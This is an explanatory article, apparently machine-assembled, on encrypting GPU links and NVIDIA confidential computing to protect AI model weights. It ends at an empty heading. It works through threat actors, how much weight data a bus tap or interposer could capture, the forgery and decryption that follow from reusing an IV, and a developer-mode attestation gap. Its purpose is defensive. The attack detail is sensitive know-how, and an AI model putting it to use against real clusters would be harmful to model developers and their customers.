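# Encrypting the links between AI chips: PCIe, NVLink and NVSwitch

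## What travels between the chips of a training cluster, and who could read it?

Interconnect encryption protects data while it moves between the chips of a computer. In artificial intelligence, the most important chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of training and running large models. A large model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, and training them on one GPU would take far too long, so developers spread the work over thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange data over circuit boards and cables. Some of this data consists of weight shards, the parts of a model's parameters that individual GPUs hold or receive.

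Encryption of stored files and internet traffic has long been routine. Data in use inside the machine stayed exposed for much longer (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI GPUs, first offered protection for data in use with its Hopper generation and continued it in the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026) described the platform for its newest generation, Rubin, in January 2026.

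### The path of a weight through one server

The DGX B300 is a Blackwell server with eight GPUs. It has two Intel host processors, 2 TB of host memory (expandable to 4 TB) and eight 3.84 TB solid-state drives for working data. The weights start in storage, either on those drives or on a remote file system. The drives encrypt what they store, which helps if someone steals one. But each drive decrypts the data before passing it on, so the weights leave it as plaintext.

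They travel over PCIe, the standard link between a host processor and devices such as drives, GPUs and network cards, into host memory, which is made up of ordinary modules in motherboard sockets. From there they cross PCIe again to reach the GPU. NVIDIA's *Components*, a reference page for the B300 board, lists eight PCIe 5.0 links of sixteen lanes each, enough for one per GPU. The GPU keeps its shard in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the GPU die in the same package. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at up to 8 TB/s. The wires between the HBM and the die never leave the package, so they are presumably much harder to tap than a memory module in a socket.

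Weights in HBM can leave the GPU by two more routes, NVLink and the network. NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-bandwidth link between GPUs, leads to NVSwitch, a switch chip that connects many GPUs. The DGX B300 has two of these chips. It also has eight network cards, each with a bandwidth of 800 gigabits per second, that connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe 6.0 and lead to the scale-out network, the Ethernet or InfiniBand network that joins servers or racks. These cards support GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology with which data can pass between a card and GPU memory without going through host memory. Two further cards serve the storage and management networks.

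Rack-scale machines use the same kinds of parts in different proportions. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack over NVLink, while earlier NVLink groups had at most eight. Its 36 Grace host processors connect to the GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip variant that NVIDIA rates at 900 GB/s.

In their default setting, none of these links encrypts anything.

### How fast the links are

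Vendors usually quote a link's bandwidth as the sum of both directions, which doubles the one-way figure. PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCIe, released version 6.0 in January 2022 with a maximum bandwidth of 256 GB/s over sixteen lanes, according to insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification* (2022). That is 128 GB/s each way (HotHardware, *PCI Express 6.0 Spec Finalized With A Huge Leap In Bandwidth*). The table gives both figures, and an eavesdropper who wants to know how fast weights can arrive at a GPU needs the one in the last column.

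| Link, per GPU | Date | Both directions together | Each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 2019 (standard) | 128 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 2022 (standard) | 256 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink 4, Hopper | 2022 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink 5, Blackwell | 2024 | 1,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| NVLink 6, Rubin, planned figure | to August 2026 | 3,600 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| NVLink 6, Rubin, revised figure | from September 2026 | 3,000 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |

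The PCIe years come from Das Sharma's *PCIe 6.0 Specification and Beyond* (2022), and the NVLink years from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

Rubin needs two rows because NVIDIA lowered its NVLink bandwidth figure. NVIDIA's NVLink table of August 2026 still gave 3,600 GB/s, marked as preliminary, and the company repeated that figure at the Hot Chips conference the same month, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It edited the product page without an announcement between 1 and 11 September, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s for a rack of 72, so older descriptions of Rubin overstate its NVLink bandwidth by a fifth. Hardwareluxx attributes the cut to signal integrity. The link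 reportedly could not run cleanly at the planned 56 GHz, and NVIDIA went back to 47 GHz.

Sources also disagree about which GPUs support PCIe 6.0. A table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU Fastest AI Chip* lists it for all Blackwell data-center GPUs, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* says Blackwell Ultra, the later version that includes the B300, is the first to have it. A chip that supports PCIe 6.0 may still use a slower link, as the B300 board does when it connects to its host at PCIe 5.0.

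A B300 reads its own memory about nine times as fast as it can receive data over NVLink, and 125 times as fast as it can receive data from the host over PCIe 5.0. Engineers who split a model across GPUs therefore have a strong reason to leave the weights in place and move something smaller, and most common methods do this.

### Which ways of splitting a model put weights on a link

Training often takes millions of steps. In each step the model makes predictions on a batch of data (the forward pass), traces the error back through its layers to work out how every weight should change (the backward pass), and then adjusts the weights slightly. Verma and Drean (2026) work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside protected hardware. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, they note that most of the copying during training is between GPUs,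 and they distinguish four ways of dividing the work: data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

Under data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the batch. To apply the same update to every copy, the GPUs exchange gradients once per step. A gradient has one number for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The weights themselves are not sent, but the gradients are about as large as the model and are worth stealing. Someone who already has an earlier copy of the weights, along with the state and settings of the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), could apply the recorded gradients to keep that copy up to date.

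Tensor parallelism cuts each layer's matrices into slices, and each GPU keeps the same slice throughout training. The GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate results that the model computes from its input. In the common design, they run an all-reduce after every attention block and every feed-forward block, which adds up the partial results from all GPUs and gives each of them the sum. Expert parallelism suits models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The GPUs send activations to whichever GPU holds the right expert and get the results back. Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs, so activations cross a link only between one group and the next. During the backward pass, the corresponding gradients travel the same paths in reverse.

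Activations carry the content of the training data, or of a user's prompt, in numerical form. They also constrain the weights. For a purely linear layer with *d* inputs, *d* linearly independent input vectors and their outputs determine the weight matrix exactly. Real layers contain non-linear steps, and a tap captures sums and fragments, so an attacker would need to do research to extract weights this way, but would need only enough storage to copy them from a link that carries them.

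Fully sharded data parallelism sends every layer's weights across the links in every training step. Ordinary data parallelism keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU, but here each of *N* GPUs permanently stores only 1/*N* of every layer. Shortly before the forward pass reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their shards so that each has the whole layer. They compute with it, then discard everything except their own shard. In the usual memory-saving setting, they gather each layer again for the backward pass. They then sum the gradients, and each GPU keeps the part that belongs to its shard.

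Loading and checkpointing also send everything, but less often. At the start of a run, the weights go from storage to the GPUs. At intervals, the GPUs send the weights and the optimizer's state back to storage as a checkpoint, from which training can resume after a failure. When each GPU loads and saves only its own shard, an eavesdropper on one GPU's PCIe link gets one shard, while an eavesdropper near the storage system can get the whole model.

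### One trillion parameters and one complete tap

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 TB of weights. Suppose 1,024 GPUs train it using only full sharding. Each GPU permanently holds 2 TB / 1,024, or just under 2 GB. Suppose also that an eavesdropper records every bit on a single GPU's NVLink, PCIe and network links.

During the forward pass, that GPU receives every shard it lacks, or 2 TB × 1,023/1,024 ≈ 1.998 TB. The tap records the remaining 2 GB, the GPU's own shard, as the GPU sends it to the others, so the eavesdropper has the complete model by the end of one forward pass. The backward pass delivers the same 2 TB again, and exchanging gradients adds roughly 2 TB in each direction if the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring. In total, one training step brings about 6 TB into the GPU.

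The first 2 TB take at least 2.2 seconds over a Blackwell GPU's NVLink, at 900 GB/s each way, and 20 seconds over its 800-gigabit network card. Training on eight-GPU servers has to use the network, because training takes far more memory than the weights alone. With Adam, a common optimizer, it takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for this trillion-parameter model. An eight-GPU server has 2.3 TB of HBM, so the model needs at least seven servers, not counting activations. A rack of 72 GPUs with 288 GB each has 20.7 TB, which might be just enough to keep all of the sharding traffic on NVLink.

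Those times also suggest why developers generally combine methods rather than train a model of this size with full sharding alone. For example, with eight-way tensor parallelism and sixteen pipeline stages, each GPU only ever needs 1/128 of the model. If full sharding operates within each of those parts, a complete tap on one GPU collects about 15.6 GB of weights, and the eavesdropper needs 127 more taps, one in each of the other parts, to get the rest. The result for full sharding alone is therefore an upper bound on what a single tap can collect.

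Tapping all the traffic is also demanding. According to Hardwareluxx, a Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink connections, each carrying 100 GB/s. If the traffic spreads evenly, a tap on one connection would see about 110 GB of the 2 TB.

However, an eavesdropper too slow to record all the weights in one training step could collect them over many steps, because the same shards are sent repeatedly and the weights change only a little each time. A recorder that could keep just one percent of the weights in each step, and could choose which percent, would have a full set after a hundred steps. Because the pieces would come from different steps, the copy's performance would have to be tested, but it would probably come close to the true model's late in training, when the weights change least.

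### The possible readers

Someone who controls the host's software can read data without physical access to the machine. In a cloud data center, a hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, divides each physical server among customers' virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all of host memory, which model weights pass through during loading. Software that controls the GPU can also make it copy out the contents of HBM. A dishonest administrator can do both, as can an intruder who has remotely taken over the administrator's account.

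Most servers can also be accessed through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer on the motherboard with its own network port. Staff use it to update firmware, turn the power on and off, and see a virtual screen. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that access to the BMC amounts to full access to everything in the server, and that misuse could be catastrophic. The BMC's port on the DGX B300 runs at 1 gigabit per second, so copying two terabytes out through it would take about four and a half hours.

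Another tenant is a customer of the same cloud who tries to break out of their own virtual machine or reach someone else's device. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that cloud companies cannot realistically vet everyone who rents a machine. For a large training run, this is probably the least worrying potential reader, because the developer normally has whole servers to itself, though storage and networks are still shared.

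A technician can attach a PCIe bus analyser, which is standard equipment for debugging new chips and testing whether they comply with the PCIe standard. The analyser sits between the host and the device, records everything that crosses the connector, and turns it into readable form. NVIDIA mounts the motherboard and GPU trays of the DGX B300 on sliding rails to give maintenance staff easy access, which also helps a technician who wants to spy on the traffic. An interposer, a circuit inserted between a chip or module and its socket, can also record signals, or alter them.

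A state service with access to the building or to the supply chain can do all of this with more time and money. It might recruit the technician, build an interposer for a link that no commercial analyser covers, or modify a board on its way from the factory. NVIDIA promises the least protection against this kind of reader. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and host memory, among the threats that confidential computing should stop. They declare "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but give no example, so a buyer cannot tell which category would include a custom-built NVLink tap. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to meet the higher security levels for model weights.

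### What confidential computing puts in their way

Confidential computing is the industry's name for hardware protection of data in use. Its basic unit is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts and hides from the host's software. Intel and AMD build support for CVMs into their server processors, as TDX and SEV-SNP respectively. The hypervisor still starts the CVM and can shut it down, but it can read only ciphertext. By default, the processor also keeps devices, including the GPU, out of the CVM's memory, so extending the protection to a GPU requires extra mechanisms on both sides of the PCIe link.

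The trust boundary is the set of chips and software allowed access to plaintext. Verma and Drean draw it at the edge of the die. They assume that an adversary with access to the host machine can read and write anything outside the die, so data must be encrypted before it leaves. HBM consists of separate dies, which this definition would exclude, but its data stays unencrypted, so in practice the boundary is the GPU package. NVSwitch was inside the boundary on Hopper, but NVIDIA moved it outside on Blackwell.

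Encrypting a link does little to protect data if the chip at the other end is counterfeit or runs altered firmware. Attestation detects both by producing signed evidence of which hardware and firmware is running, which the data's owner checks before releasing any secrets. In NVIDIA's design, the evidence relies on a key that the manufacturer fuses into each GPU, and the GPU loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret key, and programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Attestation alone would not reveal an interposer that passes every signal through unchanged, because the GPU behind it is genuine and produces a genuine report. Protection against that device has to come from encrypting the link.

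These links use the AES-GCM cipher, which NVIDIA runs with 256-bit keys. It encrypts each message and adds a tag, a short code computed from the key and the ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ, so it detects tampering. Each message also uses a new 96-bit initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key, so identical messages produce different ciphertext. Sender and receiver both count their messages and derive the IV from the count, so if an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, it fails the check.

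AES-GCM does not hide the length or timing of messages. A technician with an analyser on an encrypted link cannot read the weights but can still see how much data passed and when.

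## What does it take to encrypt a link at terabytes per second?

Both ends of an encrypted link must run AES-GCM at least as fast as the link carries data, or the GPUs will be delayed. For NVLink on a Blackwell GPU, each GPU must encrypt 900 GB and decrypt another 900 GB every second. A chip can reach these rates only by processing many blocks in parallel, which is easy for encryption but harder for computing the authentication tag.

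### Splitting up the work

AES on its own turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key. In GCM, the data itself never goes through AES. The sender joins the 96-bit IV to a 32-bit block counter, encrypts the result, and gets 16 bytes of keystream. It then combines the keystream with 16 bytes of data by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which flips each data bit wherever the keystream has a one:

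*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(*K*, IV ‖ *i* + 1)

Here *P*ᵢ is the *i*-th block of plaintext, *C*ᵢ the matching ciphertext and *K* the key, and ‖ joins two strings of bits. The receiver computes the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext to restore the plaintext. No block depends on any other, so ten engines can handle ten blocks at once. Both ends also know the next IV in advance, so they can compute the keystream before the data arrives and then only have to apply the XOR.

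The tag comes from a running sum over the ciphertext:

*Y*ᵢ = (*Y*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ᵢ) · *H*

*H* is a secret 128-bit number derived from the key, and the dot is a special multiplication whose result is again 128 bits long. After the last block the sender adds in the message's length and masks the sum with one more block of AES output. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a simple circuit running at 2 GHz has half a nanosecond for each multiplication. Designers get around this by writing the sum out. For four blocks it is

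*C*₁*H*⁴ ⊕ *C*₂*H*³ ⊕ *C*₃*H*² ⊕ *C*₄*H*

One circuit can take blocks 1 and 3 while another takes blocks 2 and 4. Each multiplies by *H*² to move from one block to its next, and a final XOR combines their results. Using more circuits requires higher powers of *H*, which the chip computes once per key. Alternatively, each engine can work on a different message.

### Counting engines

AES with a 256-bit key encrypts each 16-byte block in 14 rounds. A fast engine has separate circuitry for every round, so it works on at least 14 blocks at a time and finishes one per clock cycle. At an assumed 2 GHz, it processes 16 bytes × 2 billion = 32 GB/s. Encrypting 900 GB/s in one direction takes 900/32 = 28.1 engines, which rounds up to 29.

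Processors can also run AES in software, using dedicated instructions. The last column of the table uses 4 GB/s per server core, a round figure rather than a benchmark result.

| Link, per GPU | Each direction | Engines, one direction | Engines, both directions | Processor cores, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s | 4 | 8 | 32 |
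| NVLink 5, Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 29 | 58 | 225 |
| NVLink 6, Rubin, revised figure | 1,500 GB/s | 47 | 94 | 375 |

Rubin at its original 1,800 GB/s would have needed 57 engines in each direction. All of these counts are minimums because they assume every engine is always busy. Each of Blackwell's 18 NVLink connections carries 50 GB/s each way, which requires 1.6 engines per direction. If connections cannot share engines, each needs two per direction, so the GPU needs 36 per direction rather than 29.

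The engines use some silicon and power, but a large GPU could plausibly include a few dozen of them. NVIDIA has apparently added them to Blackwell. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says that Blackwell's NVLink has cryptography hardware that runs at "(near) line speeds", but the thread contains no measurements.

Software is a poor substitute for encryption hardware even on PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines NVIDIA's confidential mode on a server with eight Hopper-generation H100 GPUs and 168 processor cores. At 4 GB/s per core, encrypting data sent to all eight GPUs at full PCIe 5.0 speed would occupy 128 cores, and decrypting data received at the same speed would occupy another 128. Yet Hopper still relies on software for much of this work. The GPU's copy engines,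 which move data in and out of its memory, contain AES hardware, but at the other end of the link the driver calls OpenSSL, an ordinary software library.

### When the receiver may use the data

The tag covers a whole message, so the receiver cannot check the first block until the last one has arrived. SP 800-38D, the 2007 GCM standard from the US standards agency NIST, specifies that decryption returns only an error if the tag is wrong. A receiver that follows this strictly has to buffer each message until it has checked the tag.

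The delay and extra data that encryption adds depend on the length of the message. On one 50 GB/s NVLink connection, a 256-byte message takes 5 nanoseconds to arrive, so holding it until it has all arrived adds little delay, but a 16-byte tag makes it 6 percent longer. With 4,096-byte messages, the tag adds only 0.4 percent, but the wait grows to 82 nanoseconds. With 1 MB messages, the tag's added length would be negligible, but each message would take 20 microseconds to arrive, and 18 connections would need at least 18 MB of buffer in total.

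Passing data on before checking its tag would save the wait, but the receiver could then use data that an attacker had changed. An attacker can flip a bit of the plaintext by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext, without knowing the key. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. A designer can avoid a large buffer by writing decrypted data straight to its destination and telling programs it is ready only after the tag check passes. This is safe as long as nothing reads that memory before then.

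### Why an IV must never repeat

If a sender uses the same IV twice under one key, it also uses the same keystream twice. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream and gets the XOR of the two plaintexts:

*C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′

Suppose the two messages carry the same part of a weight shard in successive training steps. An eavesdropper who has the older weights, perhaps from a stolen checkpoint, can read the newer ones immediately. Without the older weights, they still learn which bits the training step changed. If one of the messages is a block of zeros, the XOR is the other message.

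Reusing an IV also makes the tags forgeable. When two messages share an IV, their tags carry the same mask, so XORing the tags removes it and leaves an equation in which *H* is the only unknown. An eavesdropper can solve it to get a short list of candidates for *H*. With the right one, they can replace a message in transit with an altered version whose tag passes the check, although they do not learn the AES key.

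An IV can repeat if a counter runs past its maximum and starts again, if a restart resets the counter but keeps the key, or if two senders share a key and both count from zero. Hopper's design addresses the last problem partly by using many keys. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 has eight logical copy engines with four keys each, or 32 in total. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions and, within each direction, for the operating system's kernel and for ordinary programs. However, all channels on one engine share its keys while each channel counts its own IVs, which is safe only if part of the IV identifies the channel.

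Under NIST SP 800-38D, a sender can build each 96-bit IV from a fixed part that identifies the device or context and a counter that goes up with every message. The sender may then encrypt as many messages as the counter has values. If it picks IVs at random, it must stop after 2³² messages, because by then the chance that two IVs have matched is about 2⁻³³, close to NIST's ceiling of 2⁻³². An NVLink 5 port sending 256-byte messages would send that many in 1.2 seconds, so fast links need counters. A 64-bit counter would last the same port about 166 years.

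NIST also limits a single message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB, because the 32-bit block counter would otherwise wrap around. Messages on a link are much shorter, so this limit hardly matters.

### How long one key can last

A key wears out slowly even if no IV ever repeats. AES never gives the same output for two different inputs under one key, so no block of keystream ever occurs twice. In a truly random stream, repeats would eventually turn up, and their absence gives an attacker a faint statistical clue. A stream of σ blocks contains about σ²/2 pairs, and two random blocks match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. This gives the standard bound:

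advantage ≤ σ² / 2¹²⁹

The advantage measures how much better than chance an attacker with unlimited computing power can tell the keystream from random bits. At 900 GB/s, a Blackwell GPU sends 78 petabytes a day over NVLink, or about 2⁵² blocks. The next table gives the bound if a single key protects all of a link's traffic in one direction.

| Link, one direction | After a day | After 30 days | After a year |
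|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 64 GB/s | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²³ | 2⁻¹⁵ |
| NVLink 5, 900 GB/s | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻⁸ |
| NVLink 6, 1,500 GB/s | 2⁻²³ | 2⁻¹³ | 2⁻⁶ |

An advantage of 2⁻²⁵ is about one in 34 million, and 2⁻¹⁵ is about one in 33,000. These figures measure how well an attacker could tell keystream from random bits, not the probability that someone reads the weights. Telling the two apart achieves much less than recovering the data, and it reveals almost nothing about the key. An attacker would also have to capture most of those 78 petabytes a day to get the full advantage. Cryptographers still like to keep such bounds very small, because nobody can take back ciphertext that an attacker has already recorded. If a designer also applied NIST's 2⁻³² ceiling for repeated IVs to this bound, one NVLink 5 key would last about two hours and one PCIe 5.0 key a little over a day.

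The bound grows with the square of the traffic, so splitting the traffic across more keys lowers the total. If *N* keys share the traffic equally, the bound for each key falls by a factor of *N*², and the total over all of them falls by a factor of *N*. Giving each of Blackwell's 18 NVLink connections its own key would lower the 30-day total from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻¹⁹, and also replacing those keys every day would lower it to 2⁻²⁴. The total rises with the number of GPUs. For a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, each with one key for its outgoing NVLink traffic, it reaches 2⁻¹⁵ after one day.

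Keys can also be assigned to pairs of GPUs rather than to cables. Gu and colleagues argue that encrypted transfers between GPUs would need a key for each pair, or 28 keys in an eight-GPU server and 2,556 in a rack of 72. Each GPU in the rack would hold keys for the other 71. An expanded AES-256 key takes up only 240 bytes, so the keys would be easy to store, but the encryption engines would have to switch keys whenever the next message is for a different GPU.

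### Key rotation on NVIDIA systems

Replacing keys while a system is running is called key rotation. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that NVIDIA's software does this automatically, and that an IV runs out only after 2⁹⁶ − 1 values. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list key rotation as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode, its confidential mode for eight Hopper GPUs, and in the single-GPU confidential modes of two Blackwell products, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (NVIDIA, 2025). Presumably, then, only Hopper's single-GPU mode supports it. In June 2024, NVIDIA had listed key rotation as missing without naming any exceptions.

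In Protected PCIe mode, the user has to shut down the CVM and start it again to get new keys. NVIDIA warns that if the keys aren't changed, a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. It advises customers to consult the latest research on AES key wear and links to a paper from 2012.

By the bound above, wear is a modest concern in this mode, which encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink. Even if a GPU sent data at full PCIe 5.0 speed under one key for a year, the advantage would stay near 2⁻¹⁵. Running out of IVs is a more pressing problem. According to the same notes, when IVs run out in Protected PCIe mode, transfers fail and the application crashes. A crash is much better than reusing an IV, but a training run can lose everything since its last checkpoint, and all eight GPUs belong to the same CVM.

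The warning also suggests that the counter is much shorter than 96 bits, since even a 64-bit counter would practically never run out. A channel sending 1 MB messages at the full speed of PCIe 5.0 would exhaust a 32-bit counter in under 19 hours. NVIDIA's notes do not give the counter's length, so an operator cannot use them to calculate a safe interval between restarts. The cautious course is to schedule restarts right after checkpoints.

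These limits date from August 2025. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page names a later release in the same driver series, R580 TRD 3, and Gu and colleagues refer to notes for a newer 590 series. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture still listed Protected PCIe as a supported mode for the H100. Anyone planning a long run in this mode should look up both key rotation and IV exhaustion in the notes for their exact driver version.

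## How is traffic between CPU and GPU encrypted on Nvidia systems today?

A CVM and a GPU in confidential mode each have memory that the other cannot read. The processor lets devices access only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared, and it leaves those pages unencrypted, so the hypervisor can read them too. The GPU blocks the host from most of its memory. On NVIDIA systems, the two therefore exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared host memory. According to Gu and colleagues, this was still the only method on Hopper and Blackwell, judging by NVIDIA's notes for its 590-series driver. The intended replacement for the bounce buffer, TDISP, would let the GPU use the CVM's memory directly.

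### The bounce buffer

In confidential mode, the GPU splits its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group at IBM Research and Ohio State University, gives an example in which 90 percent of the memory is protected.

Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and Phil Rogers explained how data gets there in a talk at an NVIDIA conference in 2023, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*. When a program sends weights to the GPU:

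1. NVIDIA's driver, running on the processor inside the CVM, encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext and its tag into the bounce buffer.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA), which means that it reads host memory without the processor's help.
3. The copy engine decrypts the data, checks the tag and writes the plaintext into the protected region.

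The copy engine encrypts results as they leave the protected region and puts them in the bounce buffer. The driver then checks the tag and decrypts the results into the CVM's private memory.

The GPU's hardware enforces part of this protection. A copy engine encrypts whatever it moves from protected to unprotected memory. Once the GPU's compute units have accessed the protected region, any attempt they make to access memory outside it causes a fault. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore can't simply write plaintext weights into unprotected memory.

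Confidential mode slows down transfers mainly because the driver relies on software encryption. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends version 3.5.0 or newer of the OpenSSL library, which encrypts faster by using AVX-512 instructions, which work on 512 bits at a time.

### Secure boot and session keys

Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for admitting a GPU to a CVM's trust boundary. The GPU must support confidential computing and run in confidential mode, its communication with the CVM must be secure, and the CVM must attest the GPU before using it. An administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset.

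The GPU then boots in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The GSP starts SEC2, a small processor that handles much of the work of confidential mode. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller also checks the first stage. Outsiders know this order from a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum and from the driver's source code. They can't observe how the GSP starts SEC2, because it happens inside the chip.

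Next, the driver in the CVM and the firmware on the GSP open a session using SPDM, a protocol for authenticating a device and agreeing keys with it. They agree on a secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which in its classic form starts from two public numbers, *g* and *p*. The driver generates a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, and the GPU generates *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

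(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ mod *p* = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ mod *p*

An eavesdropper sees both messages but can't practically compute the result on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could, so someone who recorded both the exchange and the traffic might be able to read the traffic years later.

The driver and the GPU use this shared secret to derive 44 keys: 32 for the copy engines, six for the GSP and six for SEC2. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hypervisor cannot access the keys and that the GPU destroys its copies when it resets.

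### Attestation and the model's key

Secure boot can't rule out old firmware with a valid signature but a known flaw, and someone who controls the host can change the GPU's confidential-mode setting. Attestation checks for both problems. A verifier in the CVM first checks a chain of five certificates that links the GPU to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, and it checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.

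The verifier then requests the GPU's signed report, which has room for 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The verifier compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. If all the values match, the user or NVIDIA's software sets a "ready" bit, and the driver starts accepting work.

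The ready bit alone does not prove that the GPU is safe to use. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but exposes performance counters, which could leak information about a program. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, the ready bit is already set at boot in this mode, although attestation fails. A start-up script that checked only the bit would therefore accept a GPU in developer mode.

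The owner of an encrypted model can require attestation before the decryption key is released. NVIDIA's Confidential Containers architecture, a validated design for running packaged AI programs inside CVMs, works this way, according to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A key broker, a server that holds the decryption keys, releases them to the protected environment only after remote attestation succeeds. The broker should require evidence about both the CVM and the GPU, because a sound CVM could otherwise pass the weights to a GPU whose protections are off.

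### Where a weight shard is plaintext

The table follows one shard from storage to a GPU with HBM.

| Stage | Form of the shard | Key that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage, and on its way into the CVM | Ciphertext | The owner's file key |
| Processor decrypts the file | Plaintext inside the processor | None |
| CVM's private memory | Ciphertext in the memory modules, plaintext to software in the CVM | The CVM's memory key |
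| Driver prepares the transfer | Plaintext inside the processor until encrypted | None |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext | Copy-engine session key |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Ciphertext | Copy-engine session key |
| Copy engine, then HBM | Plaintext inside the GPU package | None |

The owner has to encrypt the file because the drive's own encryption doesn't protect data once it leaves the drive. Memory encryption doesn't stop a program with enough privileges in the same confidential virtual machine (CVM) from reading the shard of the weights, so an intruder who takes over the CVM's operating system can copy the weights without intercepting traffic on any link.

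The last stage is different on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Its memory chips are outside the GPU package, and according to NVIDIA's notes, the card encrypts traffic to them.

Outsiders have only partly confirmed the stages most relevant to weight theft. Model weights go through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant part of CUDA is closed source, so Gu and colleagues replaced OpenSSL with a modified version and recorded the encryption calls. They found that CUDA was using keys belonging to the copy engines and SEC2. This fits NVIDIA's description, but the researchers label their account of the full route "speculation", and in their 2026 paper they rate both the route's confidentiality and its integrity as unknown. Neither paper describes a more direct test of confidentiality, in which an operator would send a recognizable pattern to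 the GPU and search the shared memory for it from the hypervisor.

### How commands reach the GPU

The GPU also needs commands, and an attacker who could alter them might make it compute wrong answers. Normally, the driver writes a list of commands into host memory, puts a pointer to that list in a queue, and advances a counter that marks the end of the queue. When the GPU finishes, it updates a number in memory, called a semaphore, which the driver watches.

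A copy engine can decrypt a list of encrypted commands only after receiving a command to do so, and that first command must reach the GPU without relying on the copy engine to decrypt it. For memory-management commands, NVIDIA solves this problem with SEC2, which accepts unencrypted commands if they carry a valid authentication code made with a session key.

At startup, the driver uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of command channels inside the GPU's protected region. The main channel in each pair begins with a fixed command that decrypts the instructions that come next. For each task, the driver encrypts the task's commands and the instructions for launching them, then puts both in shared memory. The fixed command decrypts the launch instructions into protected memory. The launch instructions then decrypt the task's commands and start them on another copy engine. The second channel then returns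 the main channel to its fixed command, ready for the next task. The GPU encrypts the semaphores for these channels before writing them to shared memory.

Gu and colleagues worked out this sequence from NVIDIA's open-source memory driver. They could not do the same for kernel launches, the commands that start a program on the GPU's compute units, because these go through the closed-source part of CUDA. Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers say that the programs and the launch commands are encrypted in transit.

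### Features that stop working

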